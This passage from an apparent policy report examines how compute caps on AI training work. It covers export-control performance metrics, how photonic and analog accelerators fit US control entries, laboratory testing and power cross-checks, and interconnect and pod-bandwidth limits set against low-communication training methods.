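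The revised entry controls any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. If a manufacturer divided the design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below the main threshold, but would still need a licence because its density would remain about 19.

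A manufacturer can lower the density by slowing a chip without shrinking it. Nvidia's H20 uses a full-size Hopper die but has a TPP of only 2,368, for a density of 2.9. IFP says Nvidia designed it to comply with the thresholds. Buyers can still combine H20s, but they need almost seven, with almost seven times as much silicon, to match one H100. The density test therefore makes it expensive to assemble computing power from permitted chips.

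This works because die area is a rough measure of how much advanced silicon a chip uses, but an optical part might have no area that counts. The regulations count only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. A photonic die consists mainly of light channels and is usually made with an older manufacturing process, so its area would be excluded. If the device had no modern logic die, there would be no area to divide its TPP by, and if it had a small one for control, dividing all its TPP by that die's area could give a very high density.

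Including the optical area would not fully solve the problem. Some photonic designs send many wavelengths through the same circuit, so their throughput can rise while their area stays the same. Other machines, such as Microsoft's planned computer, have no obvious die. That computer would have a TPP of 3.2 million at its projected speed. If each of its 25 modules counts as one square of 4 by 4 centimetres, the density is 80. If each module counts as three such squares, for its LEDs, modulator and detectors, the density is 27. A regulator could choose either method, but neither would show how much scarce manufacturing capacity the machine uses.

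### Naming a chip "or equivalent"

A limit can name a specific chip, as the proposals for caps in H200s and GB300s did, but then it doesn't cover other hardware. The usual fix is to write "1,000 H100s or equivalent", which requires someone to decide how many H100s each device counts as.

The effect on a cap stated in chips depends on the kind of work the chips do. CRN Asia and NVIDIA give several comparisons between Rubin and Blackwell, all of which come from NVIDIA. The table applies each comparison to a cap of 1,000 Blackwells or equivalent.

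| Basis for comparison | Rubin, with Blackwell as 1 | Rubins allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of NVLink connections | 2 | 500 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.8 | 357 |
| Training speed at 4 bits | 3.5 | 286 |
| GPUs needed for the same training | 4 | 250 |
| Inference speed at 4 bits | 5 | 200 |

An owner would argue for the first row and a cautious regulator for the last, and both could cite Nvidia. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to advertise large gains. IFP examined Nvidia's claim that Blackwell is 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference (running a finished model) and found that it compared the best case for Blackwell with the worst case for the H200. IFP estimated that the two chips had nearly equal performance per dollar for many inference workloads.

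Specifying arithmetic speed narrows the range but leaves the number format open, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also does. By IFP's measure, a B300 counts for three times as many H100-equivalents when a developer can use its 4-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed, so a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents could allow 440 B300s at 8-bit speed or only 147 at 4-bit speed. The Ascend 910C has no 4-bit mode, but its peak speed differs from its performance in practice. The same cap would allow about 1,320 of them by peak speed and 1,670 by the performance DeepSeek's researchers found.

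Once officials have assigned a value to each chip model, inspectors can go back to counting chips, but the cap then limits total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents. A new photonic accelerator would have no assigned value until someone had measured how many operations it performs per second, and at what precision.

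## Can aggregate throughput be measured across different kinds of hardware?

At 16 bits, the example training run needs an aggregate TPP of about 2.3 billion, whether the developer uses devices at H100 speed or a hundredth as many that are each 100 times as fast. A cap on aggregate throughput therefore stays equally strict if devices become 100 times as fast, while a cap on the number of chips would become 100 times looser. But applying a throughput cap requires a score for every device, and neither US export law nor laboratory testing yet provides a reliable one for optical and analog hardware.

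### What a throughput cap holds constant

Under a throughput cap, faster devices may save money, floor space and electricity, but they don't shorten a training run. If a jump in k changes the limit's effect, it usually makes the limit stricter. Devices at k = 100 with only an H100's links would run the example at about 16% utilisation instead of 40%, so the same cap on peak throughput would allow only two-fifths as much training.

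US officials have used aggregate TPP even where a chip count would work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) limits sales of a chip to China to 50% of its US sales. Its introduction describes the limit as a share of the product shipped, but the binding text compares aggregate TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single product with a single TPP score.

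### Does export law count an optical chip?

The main US export control entry for AI chips, 3A090, begins "Integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units", according to the August 2026 text on eCFR. Optical cores and analog memory arrays calculate with continuous quantities, so neither is digital in the ordinary sense. Other entries on the same control list distinguish between digital, hybrid and analog computers, which suggests that the word "digital" in 3A090 was chosen deliberately.

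The rest of the entry partly supports a broader reading. A note lists neural processors, in-memory processors and co-processors as examples, and in-memory processors are often analog. TPP is the sum of the scores of "all processing units on the integrated circuit", and the instructions for calculating it don't specify that these units must be digital. A chip that combines an optical core with a digital control unit might therefore qualify because of the control unit and have the optical core counted in its score.

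Suppose the optical core would score 100,000 TPP and the control unit 100. If only digital units count, the chip scores 100, far below the entry's thresholds. If one digital unit is enough to bring in everything else, the chip scores 100,100, more than six H100s combined. A manufacturer could also put the control unit on a separate die. If officials then treated the optical die as its own integrated circuit, it would have no score because it would contain no digital unit.

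#### The entry for optical and neural computers

The export list has an entry for optical computers, 4A004, with no minimum speed. But it defines them as computers that represent data with light and whose logic elements are based on "directly coupled optical devices". None of the machines from Lightmatter, Lightelligence and Microsoft clearly fits this definition, because the first two companies' processors turn light into electrical signals to add up the results, and Microsoft's machine does so on every loop.

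The same entry covers neural computers, which it describes as devices whose hardware can adjust the weights and number of their connections based on previous data. A photonic chip that updates its own weights during training might qualify. IBM's memory chip is a weaker candidate if its weights are trained elsewhere and then written into it.

Even a computer that fits 4A004 does not automatically count towards the 12 million TPP limit. According to National Law Review, the new control covers 3A090 (except its paragraph on memory chips), 4A090, the related ".z" paragraphs, and associated software and technology. The .z paragraph of 4A004 covers only computers that also meet the performance parameters of 4A090. 4A090 expressly includes analog computers, but only those containing a chip that meets the limits in 3A090, so whether an analog computer counts still depends on the words "digital processing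 units".

| Entry | What it covers | Would an optical accelerator fit? | Covered by the 12 million TPP control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090 | chips with digital processing units above set TPP levels | unclear | yes |
| 4A090 | digital, hybrid and analog computers that contain such a chip | only if one of its chips meets 3A090 | yes |
| 4A004 | optical and neural computers of any speed | hybrids probably not | only if they also meet 4A090's performance parameters |
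| 3A991.p | other chips with at least 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s of data transfer | yes, if it is an integrated circuit | no |

The last entry in the table shows that a broader definition is possible. It doesn't require a digital processing unit, and its threshold is so low that Lightelligence's PACE, at 8.2 TOPS, would just exceed it. But it brings much lighter controls than 3A090, and it doesn't adjust for bit length, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

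#### What happens to chips outside the entries

US export law uses TPP to score chips in entry 3A090. On the most natural reading, a chip outside that entry adds nothing to aggregate TPP. A data centre could therefore give a Chinese customer 700 H100s, worth about 11 million TPP, and 100 unlisted optical machines that each match 100 H100s (k = 100). The customer would have the throughput of 10,700 H100s and still be under the limit.

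The gap also affects ordinary chips. Nvidia's H20, with 2,368 TPP and a performance density of 2.9, falls just outside every part of 3A090. A hundred thousand H20s would have a combined 237 million TPP, almost 20 times the limit, but none of them would be a listed chip. According to National Law Review, BIS can still require a licence in individual cases by informing a company that particular items present an unacceptable risk of use in a restricted data centre.

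The legal question makes no practical difference yet for existing photonic processors. Lightmatter's processor has a TPP of about 1,048 if officials accept its operations as 16-bit, which is below the lowest threshold in 3A090, 1,600. A successor would have to be almost five times as fast to reach the main threshold of 4,800.

### Calculating TPP for an optical core

If officials decide that an optical core counts, they need its operations per second and a bit length. In an example with ordinary chips from the technical notes on eCFR, 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits both score 4,800. The scoring formula works reasonably well for such chips because they usually slow down when they process longer numbers.

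An optical array completes the same number of multiplications per step however its manufacturer labels them, so the bit length matters much more to its score. TPP uses the bit length of the longest input, which in a neural network means the data or the weights, never the output. Inside an optical core, the data and weights are represented by brightness and transparency, which have no bit length. Officials would have to take a bit length from the electronics around the core or from a measurement of the core's precision.

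IBM's chip has 8-bit data inputs and weights equivalent to about 4 bits. At 63.1 TOPS, it scores 505 using the bit length of the data and 252 using that of the weights. The official score is 505 because the rule uses the longest input. A manufacturer could raise the official score further by fitting a 16-bit converter to the input, even though noise in the array would destroy most of the extra detail.

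#### One chip at three bit lengths

Simulations by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues imply a large photonic chip with 8,000 TOPS and weights of about 4 bits. If officials accept a bit length of 16 instead of 4 without any loss of speed, the chip's TPP quadruples.

The chip could also actually process longer numbers by dividing them into 4-bit pieces. An 8-bit number has two pieces, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes four passes through the array. A 16-bit number has four pieces, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 16 passes. Electronics then combine the results. The table assumes that each pass is accurate enough for this to work.

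| Bit length | Speed if only the label changes | TPP | Speed if the chip combines 4-bit passes | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 TOPS | 32,000 | 8,000 TOPS | 32,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 TOPS | 64,000 | 2,000 TOPS | 16,000 |
| 16 | 8,000 TOPS | 128,000 | 500 TOPS | 8,000 |

The same chip could score from 8,000 to 128,000, equivalent to between half an H100 and eight H100s. Because the highest score counts, a chip that actually combines passes would get its 4-bit score of 32,000, and a customer could rent 375 of them within the 12 million limit. If the manufacturer's 16-bit label counted, the customer could rent only 93.

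#### Using effective bits

Effective bits would be a fairer measure than the width of a converter. Engineers calculate them from the ratio of the signal to noise and distortion, in decibels:

effective bits = (ratio − 1.76) / 6.02

Eight effective bits therefore require a ratio of about 50 decibels. A laboratory can measure this ratio, but the result may change with temperature, calibration and clock rate.

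Effective bits also conflict with the rule that the highest score counts, because the official score could then come from the noisiest setting at which the hardware can run. A core with 8,000 TOPS at 4 effective bits scores 32,000. If it averages four readings to gain one bit, it has 2,000 TOPS at 5 bits and scores only 10,000. If its electronics could run four times as fast at 3 effective bits, it would score 96,000 in a mode that few developers would want to use for training.

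To avoid this, a rule would have to set the maximum error an operation can have and still count. The same export list has a precedent in its entry for quantum computers, which combines size with accuracy. It covers machines with 34 to 99 qubits (the basic units of quantum computing) only if a standard operation has an error of at most 1 in 10,000, but it covers machines with 2,000 or more qubits whatever their error rate.

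#### Number formats and fixed optics

Lightmatter's block format raises a similar problem, because the optical core multiplies numbers shorter than 16 bits even though the format is labelled 16-bit. Officials could count all 16 bits, only the bits that enter the core, or those bits plus a share of the block's common scale factor. The choice also affects digital chips, because some low-precision formats use shared scale factors too.

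Sparsity is easier to handle, because TPP already excludes the speedup from skipping zero weights. A basic optical core gets no such speedup, because light passes through every cell of an array whether or not the cell's weight is zero.

TPP is harder to apply to a device whose weights never change, because the notes on TPP don't require adjustable ones. Read literally, they would give the vision chip ACCEL a score of 36,400 at 8 bits, more than two H100s combined, although its fixed optics can't train a language model. If the word "digital" excluded those optics, ACCEL would lose almost all of that score. Neither score indicates much about how useful the chip would be in a cluster.

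### Datasheets and laboratory tests

For most chips, the measurement starts with the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, which the official notes treat as the chip's rate. This gives officials some protection against understatement, because companies want to advertise fast products, but it doesn't help with a chip that a company builds only for itself and never advertises.

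Chip factories also rely on designers' figures. Under the August 2026 regulations, a factory had to presume that an advanced chip was controlled. An approved or authorised designer could overcome this presumption by attesting to a low enough score, or the factory or an approved packaging company could do so by showing that the chip had few enough transistors (the basic limit was 30 billion). Holland & Knight report that the November rule reduced the ways to overcome the presumption. A transistor count would be a poor check on a photonic chip, because its optical core can do the multiplications with very few transistors.

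The January rule also requires an independent test. It applies to chips exported to China and Macau that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and built-in memory are no higher than those stated in the licence application. The laboratory can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip.

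The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory can't be controlled by a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The agency can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time. These conditions make the tester more trustworthy, but the rule doesn't prescribe a test method.

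#### Why a benchmark gives only a minimum

The obvious test is to multiply two large matrices and time the result. For two n × n matrices, the calculation takes about 2n³ operations, so the measured rate is:

operations per second = 2n³ / time

With n = 16,384, this is 8.8 trillion operations, which an H100 at full 16-bit speed would finish in 8.9 milliseconds. If the test takes 12 milliseconds, the chip has delivered 733 trillion operations per second. This shows that the chip can do at least that much, but it may be capable of more, since poor software, a low clock setting or slow memory could have slowed the test.

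To certify that a chip's TPP is no higher than stated, a laboratory needs to establish an upper limit. For a digital chip, it can calculate the limit from the number of arithmetic units and their highest clock rate, if it has reliable design documents. It can then use the benchmark to catch a chip that is faster than its documents imply. For an optical core, the laboratory would multiply 2N² by the number of steps per second, and by the number of data streams if several pass through at once. But the highest usable step rate depends on the modulators, the converters and how much error the user will accept.

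A benchmark of an analog device also has to check the answers, which the tester can do without repeating the whole calculation. If the device multiplies A by B and returns C, the tester picks a random vector x, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C × x. For the matrices above, this takes about 1/5,500 as many operations as the original multiplication. The difference gives an estimate of the device's error, so one test can establish its speed at a known precision.

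The choice of benchmark can still greatly change the result. Suppose a hypothetical 1,000 × 1,000 optical array has a peak of 20,000 TOPS and takes 1 millisecond to load new weights. If it processes 100,000 input vectors between loads, it computes for only 10 microseconds per load and averages about 200 TOPS, roughly a tenth of an H100's throughput at 8 bits. With 40 million vectors between loads, it averages 16,000 TOPS, roughly the throughput of eight H100s.

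#### Peak or delivered speed

Delivered speed is closer than peak speed to what a developer can use, so the owner of an optical cluster might reasonably object to a score based on a peak the cluster never reaches. But delivered speed depends on the model, the software and the rest of the cluster, so an owner could lower it by running inefficient software during an inspection and raise it afterwards. Peak speed is harder for the owner to reduce, though it may overstate what the cluster can do.

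A cap on peak throughput works better as an upper limit on training capacity than as an estimate of it. Two clusters with the same aggregate TPP may differ severalfold in how much training they can do, especially if one has fast devices with slow links.

### Electric power as a cross-check

An inspector can compare a cluster's declared throughput with its electricity use. If an operator declares 700 H100s at 700 watts each, the chips should draw no more than about 490 kilowatts. Cooling, host computers and networks add to this, but the operator would need a good explanation if the site used 5 megawatts. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both GPU imports and power use, which would allow this kind of comparison.

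The January rule also requires an exporter to state the peak power a chip uses at its maximum TPP. However, power isn't among the specifications that the rule names for the laboratory to confirm.

The check works only if the inspector knows how much energy the hardware uses per operation. A new type of accelerator can change that figure by a factor of 100 or more. The table shows the power needed to reach 12 million TPP with devices from earlier in the report, using the bit lengths their developers give. The figures exclude power for networking and cooling.

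| Hardware | Devices needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | 530 kW |
| Lightmatter's processor | 11,500 | 910 kW |
| IBM's analog memory chip | 24,000 | 150 kW |
| Microsoft's planned optical computer | 4 | 3 kW |

IBM's figure is low partly because it covers only the matrix multiplication. Lightmatter's processor would use more power than the H100 for the same throughput, so an inspector who assumed H100 efficiency would overestimate its throughput. The same assumption would make the inspector underestimate the throughput of Microsoft's planned computer, by a far larger margin. Four of those machines would draw about as much electricity as an electric oven and would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

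Power thresholds, such as the 10 megawatts in BIS's 2025 guidance, have the same weakness. Ten megawatts can run about 14,300 H100s, which total 226 million TPP. At Microsoft's projected efficiency, the same power could run hardware totaling 40 billion TPP. High power use can still alert an inspector to undeclared hardware, but low power use would no longer show that a site had little computing power.

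### How an owner could stay below the limit on paper

A company can appear to stay below a throughput cap by publishing a specification lower than the chip's real peak. Independent tests make this riskier only if they look for hidden capacity instead of just confirming that the chip can run at the published speed. Analog chip manufacturers can defend a low figure more easily than digital ones, because they can say that a faster mode is too noisy to count.

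Capacity can also increase after inspection. A chip may leave the factory with some units switched off or with a low clock limit that later software can remove. The January rule requires exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch or an earlier shipment, but this doesn't reveal changes made after the chip arrives. The technical notes help in principle because they use the highest rate theoretically possible, not the current setting.

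Upgrades are a particular problem for optical hardware because its speed depends partly on components outside the optical chip. If an owner adds lasers and detectors so that a circuit can carry 16 data streams instead of four, throughput rises fourfold, but the chip and its serial number stay the same. An inspector would also need to record the lasers, modulators and converters, and check them again after maintenance.

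Companies could also try to avoid the limit by dividing a cluster into parts that each stay below the threshold. US regulators add up linked data centres and expect data centres to check who owns or controls their customers. National Law Review explains that this check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limit through restructurings or spin-offs. If a data centre can't or won't provide the information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead, or the law presumes that it knew about the restricted use.

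According to Holland & Knight, the rule's limit doesn't apply to computing power provided exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the operator files a report. Because the same accelerators could train other models, someone has to check how the customer uses them, which a TPP score doesn't measure.

### When one device is most of the limit

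A cap on total throughput becomes coarse as devices get faster. The table takes the H100's TPP as 15,832, so at k = 100 one device has about 1.58 million TPP, and the 12 million limit allows at most seven. At k = 1,000, a single device exceeds the limit.

| k | TPP per device | Devices within the limit | Share of the limit they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,832 | 757 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 158,000 | 75 | 99% |
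| 100 | 1.58 million | 7 | 92% |
| 300 | 4.75 million | 2 | 79% |
| 500 | 7.92 million | 1 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 15.8 million | 0 | 0% |

Small disputes over the score then have large effects. If a manufacturer rated its k = 100 device 5.3% lower, each customer could have eight instead of seven. If it persuaded officials to use half the bit length with no increase in speed, each customer could have 15. With H100s, a 5.3% lower score would allow about 5% more chips, but each chip would be a small share of the total computing power.

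Once k passes about 758, the rule stops limiting clusters and instead requires a licence for every machine, even one that isn't connected to anything. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, so it would reach this point at a k just above 16.

Customers would probably share such large devices, so it matters what "access" means. Suppose a customer rents a k = 1,000 device for one hour a day. During that hour, the customer has access to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. Averaged over the day, the customer has access to 660,000 TPP, equivalent to about 42 H100s. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, the customer could complete about 6.5 × 10^23 operations in a year.

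A customer using 757 H100s around the clock could complete 18 times as many operations without exceeding the limit. A strict limit on peak access would therefore restrict the customer who can do less training. A limit on average use would avoid this, but the operator would have to reliably record each customer's time on the device, and a customer could save up its allowance for a short, intense run.

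### The objection that better algorithms make the limit obsolete

Even a perfect measure of throughput wouldn't show how much a developer can achieve with it, because algorithms improve. Estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggest that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. At that rate, a fixed amount of hardware would be about 100 times as effective in five years, and 757 H100s could do work that would take about 75,000 with today's methods. Progress in algorithms would therefore loosen the throughput cap, even though a jump in k would not.

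This is a serious weakness, but it is not a reason to count chips instead, because a chip cap would loosen both as algorithms improved and as chips got faster. If chip speed also grew by 31% a year, as it did at 8-bit precision between the H100 and the B200, the same number of chips could do almost 400 times as much after five years.

A regulator could lower the throughput cap to compensate, but to keep pace with algorithmic progress at that rate, it would have to cut the cap by 60% a year. After five years, a cap of 12 million TPP would have fallen to about 118,000, or seven H100s. An ordinary eight-chip server would need a licence, and officials would be inspecting much of the computer industry to control a few developers.

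How much the objection matters depends on what the cap is for. Export controls aim to keep one group of developers behind another. If both groups learn of the same algorithms, a limit on hardware can preserve much of the gap even as everyone's models improve. Under a treaty meant to keep anyone from building a model above a certain level of ability, a throughput cap can only delay dangerous training. Each improvement in algorithms shortens the delay, and the permitted hardware will eventually be enough to build such a model.

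## Could the cap be set on interconnect capacity instead?

A regulator could limit the links between chips instead of the chips themselves, since chips that exchange data too slowly can't train one model together. This would only partly solve the problem of faster chips. At k = 100, a cap on total link capacity would let 36 to 53 times as many clusters carry out the example training run, compared with 100 times as many under a cap on chips. The United States limited the links of individual chips in 2022 and dropped the limit a year later. Newer proposals would divide chips into small groups with a very slow connection to everything outside. This would prevent training across groups with today's methods, but not a run that fits inside one group.

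### Four meanings of capacity

Suppose a cluster has 32 H100s in four servers of eight, connected to one network switch. Counting both directions, each chip can exchange 900 GB/s with the others in its server over NVLink and 100 GB/s with the rest of the cluster over InfiniBand. Each chip therefore has 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth, and the sum over all links is 32 TB/s.

Engineers also measure the bandwidth across the worst cut, which is the lowest bandwidth between any two equal halves of a cluster. Here the worst cut puts two servers on each side, so the 16 chips in one half, at 100 GB/s each, can exchange 1.6 TB/s with the other half. If each server is a pod, the bandwidth leaving a pod is 8 × 100 = 800 GB/s.

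The four quantities respond differently when the cluster changes.

| Quantity | Four servers | Eight servers | Four servers, InfiniBand a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per chip | 1,000 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s | 910 GB/s |
| Sum over all links | 32 TB/s | 64 TB/s | 29 TB/s |
| Bandwidth across the worst cut | 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 0.16 TB/s |
| Bandwidth leaving one server | 800 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 80 GB/s |

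Bandwidth per chip stays the same when the cluster doubles, so a limit on it allows any number of chips. Total bandwidth over all links grows with the cluster, but most of it is NVLink, so the total barely falls when the network between servers becomes too slow for a run that spans several of them. Bandwidth across the worst cut reflects both cluster size and network speed, but an inspector needs a complete map of the network to calculate it. Bandwidth leaving a pod is easier to check, but the rule has to define a pod and limit its size separately.

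### The 600 GB/s rule

The US export controls of October 2022 restricted an AI chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP, and a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s across all its inputs and outputs except those to memory. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, scored 4,992 and had exactly 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips with slower links for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with 400 instead of 900. Both did the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training as fast as the original chips.

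The H800's slower links were a modest handicap. In the example run, each H100-speed device receives an average of 11 GB/s from the other devices in its replica, while an H800 can receive 200 GB/s. Nvidia also left the connection to the network between servers at full speed. Some layouts seem to depend more on NVLink, judging by the GPT-3 model by Hu and colleagues. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

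In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using interconnect bandwidth to decide which chips to restrict. It cited public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of how the old rule had affected national security. More specifically, it said in the rule that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. Without the bandwidth test, the A800 and H800 were restricted on processing power alone, because both had a TPP above 4,800.

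The old test was also unclear. One commenter asked the bureau to explain how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. The bureau replied that it was keeping the parameter and rewriting the notes, but the new thresholds in the same rule use only TPP and performance density.

A fast optical accelerator would have exposed a larger gap. A device with k = 100 and 599 GB/s of links would have stayed below the second threshold, so a buyer could have ordered any number without triggering this control. Its links would still have slowed it down. With 300 GB/s in each direction and 80 GB of memory per device, the example run would need at least 5,300 devices to carry the traffic inside replicas, compared with 1,450 for the arithmetic alone and 145,000 at H100 speed.

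### Fixed sets

Later proposals keep the links inside a pod fast and slow down the links out of it. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a version called the fixed set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, in which each chip is allowed to exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. A secure component in the hardware checks the connections. If it detects altered firmware or an extra chip, the chips stop working.

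O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of another chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip communicates with no more than a set number of others, and a regulator could later raise or lower that number. This would suit large clusters better than a fixed set of chips, because their chips fail regularly and operators have to replace them. It is still an open question how to let operators replace chips in a fixed set without letting them enlarge it.

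No chip enforces such a limit yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one possible value, less than 1 GB/s outside an authorised pod, from a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The effect would depend on whether each chip had 1 GB/s or the whole pod shared it. In the example run, a replica of 200 devices receives about 4 TB of gradient data in each 4.1-second step. That transfer would take 20 seconds at 1 GB/s per device, making the run about five times slower, or more than an hour if the whole replica shared 1 GB/s, making it about a thousand times slower.

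### How much a slow outside link delays training

Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the networking equipment, so that it could also apply to chips already in use. Each pod would connect to the rest of the data centre through a device with two speed settings, such as 400 gigabits per second and 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the setting in person or through security cameras, without seeing the owner's code or data.

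The slow setting would suit a pod that serves a finished text model, because the text going in and out takes up far less data than gradients. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difference with Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-weight model that Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. At 2 bytes per weight, a complete gradient is about 810 GB. Each batch took 6.2 seconds, so a pod would have to send and receive about 131 GB/s.

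The estimate for serving starts from a reported speed of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which scales to 40,000 on a pod of 128. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. The pod therefore needs only 85 kilobytes per second of bandwidth, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

A limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) is just above what serving needs. At that rate, an ordinary gradient exchange would take 75 days instead of a few seconds.

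Scher and Thiergart chose this limit to account for training methods that need much less communication. They suppose that a developer exchanges updates once every 100 batches and compresses each update a hundredfold. The pod would then have to transfer 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. Under the limit, each exchange would take about 18 hours, so training would still be roughly 100 times slower, and a three-month run would take about 25 years.

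A developer could also place different layers of the model in different pods, so that the pods exchange activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the slow link could carry 12.5 tokens per second for a model with an unusually narrow width of 5,000 numbers per token. Even if better methods made this 100 times as fast, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

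#### Exceptions and weak points

Loading the model into a pod over the slow link would also take 75 days, so the device would have to allow fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could exchange gradients during these transfers, but each pod would have to train alone for about 28,000 Llama-sized batches between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 batches.

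The slow link also has to be the pod's only connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could be enough to connect pods for training, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Pods that generate images or video might need more than 1 megabit per second, and inspectors would have to watch them more closely.

Changes in training could weaken the limit too. If developers spent most of their computing power generating text for models to learn from, much of the work would be like serving models to users. Each pod could do it separately, so the slow link would hardly delay it.

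### Training that rarely communicates

In low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many batches, then shares only the changes in its weights. The groups average these changes and continue from the same new weights. If they do this every 500 batches, instead of combining gradients after every batch, they communicate 500 times less often.

Scher and Thiergart review early results:

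- The DiLoCo researchers reported performance similar to standard training for a model with 150 million weights, with 500 batches between exchanges.
- A later team scaled the method to 1.1 billion weights. The results were slightly worse than standard training with 125 batches between exchanges, and worse again with 500.
- Another team trained a model with 7 billion weights this way, but Scher and Thiergart think its comparison with standard training did not properly account for the amount of computing used.

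Compression can reduce the data further. CocktailSGD, which sends only some of the gradient's entries and stores them with fewer bits, made gradients 117 times smaller without hurting results. But its developers tested it on fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model and may be easier than training from scratch.

Scher and Thiergart think the two reductions could combine to a factor of about 10,000. In the example run, this would cut the data each replica receives from about 970 gigabytes per second to 97 megabytes per second, or 0.8 gigabits per second. An ordinary fibre connection could carry that, and it is far below the draft treaty's cutoff of 25 gigabits per second. Inspectors could therefore no longer identify such a cluster by its link speed and would have to show that the machines were working on the same run.

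The combined figure is an estimate from separate experiments, and real runs are still much smaller. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds by April 2026. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/170 of the EU threshold and 1/8,000 of the example run. These projects show that training over slow links is possible, but they don't show that a trillion-weight model would learn equally well.

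#### How long a link limit would remain useful

Scher and Thiergart consider their pod limits highly feasible and estimate they would take less than two years to develop. They doubt that better methods will reduce gradient traffic to the level of text traffic, but they expect the limits would need adjusting.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates external limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term but limits built into chips as speculative. It also finds no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation answers part of this question, since it compares training with text services but not with scientific work such as climate modelling. They present it as an illustration, not a finished standard.

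*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes fixed sets, among other measures, but calls their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving so quickly. It suggests using interconnect bandwidth in secondary checks rather than as the main trigger for restrictions, since bandwidth is more complex and variable than operations per second.

That seems the more realistic long-term role for link limits. A fixed limit could become useless as methods improve, and a regulator would learn of the improvement only if developers published it.

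### What happens when each device does more

A jump in k affects a cap on total capacity differently from a cap on pods. The original cluster of 145,000 H100-speed devices has links that can deliver 500 GB/s to each device, or 72,500 TB/s in total. Suppose a regulator sets the cap at that amount. The table shows how many clusters, each able to complete the example run in about 100 days, would fit under the cap.

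| k | Memory per device | Link capacity of one cluster | Clusters allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 GB | 72,500 TB/s | 1 |
| 10 | 80 GB | 7,250 TB/s | 10 |
| 100 | 80 GB | 2,030 TB/s | 36 |
| 1,000 | 80 GB | 1,620 TB/s | 45 |
| 10 | 800 GB | 7,250 TB/s | 10 |
| 100 | 8 TB | 1,380 TB/s | 53 |
| 1,000 | 80 TB | 145 TB/s | 500 |

The cap loosens mainly because today's clusters have spare interconnect capacity. The original cluster uses an average of only 2,300 TB/s, about 3% of what its links can carry. A cap set at 2,300 TB/s would loosen far less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 at k = 100. But the original cluster could meet that cap only by removing most of its NVLink, and the remaining links would handle bursts of traffic poorly.

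If the cap covers only the network between replicas, its effect depends on how much memory each device has. If memory stays at 80 GB per device, traffic on this network falls more than a hundredfold at k = 100, so the cap could loosen even more than a cap on chip count. If memory also grows a hundredfold, the traffic doesn't fall, and a cap set close to the traffic level would still bind.

#### When a run fits inside one pod

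A pod limit fails more abruptly. At 40% utilisation, 128 devices would take about 310 years to complete the example run at H100 speed, three years at k = 100, and less than four months at k = 1,000. Training inside a single pod sends no gradient traffic to other pods, so even an outside link of 1 megabit per second would not slow it down.

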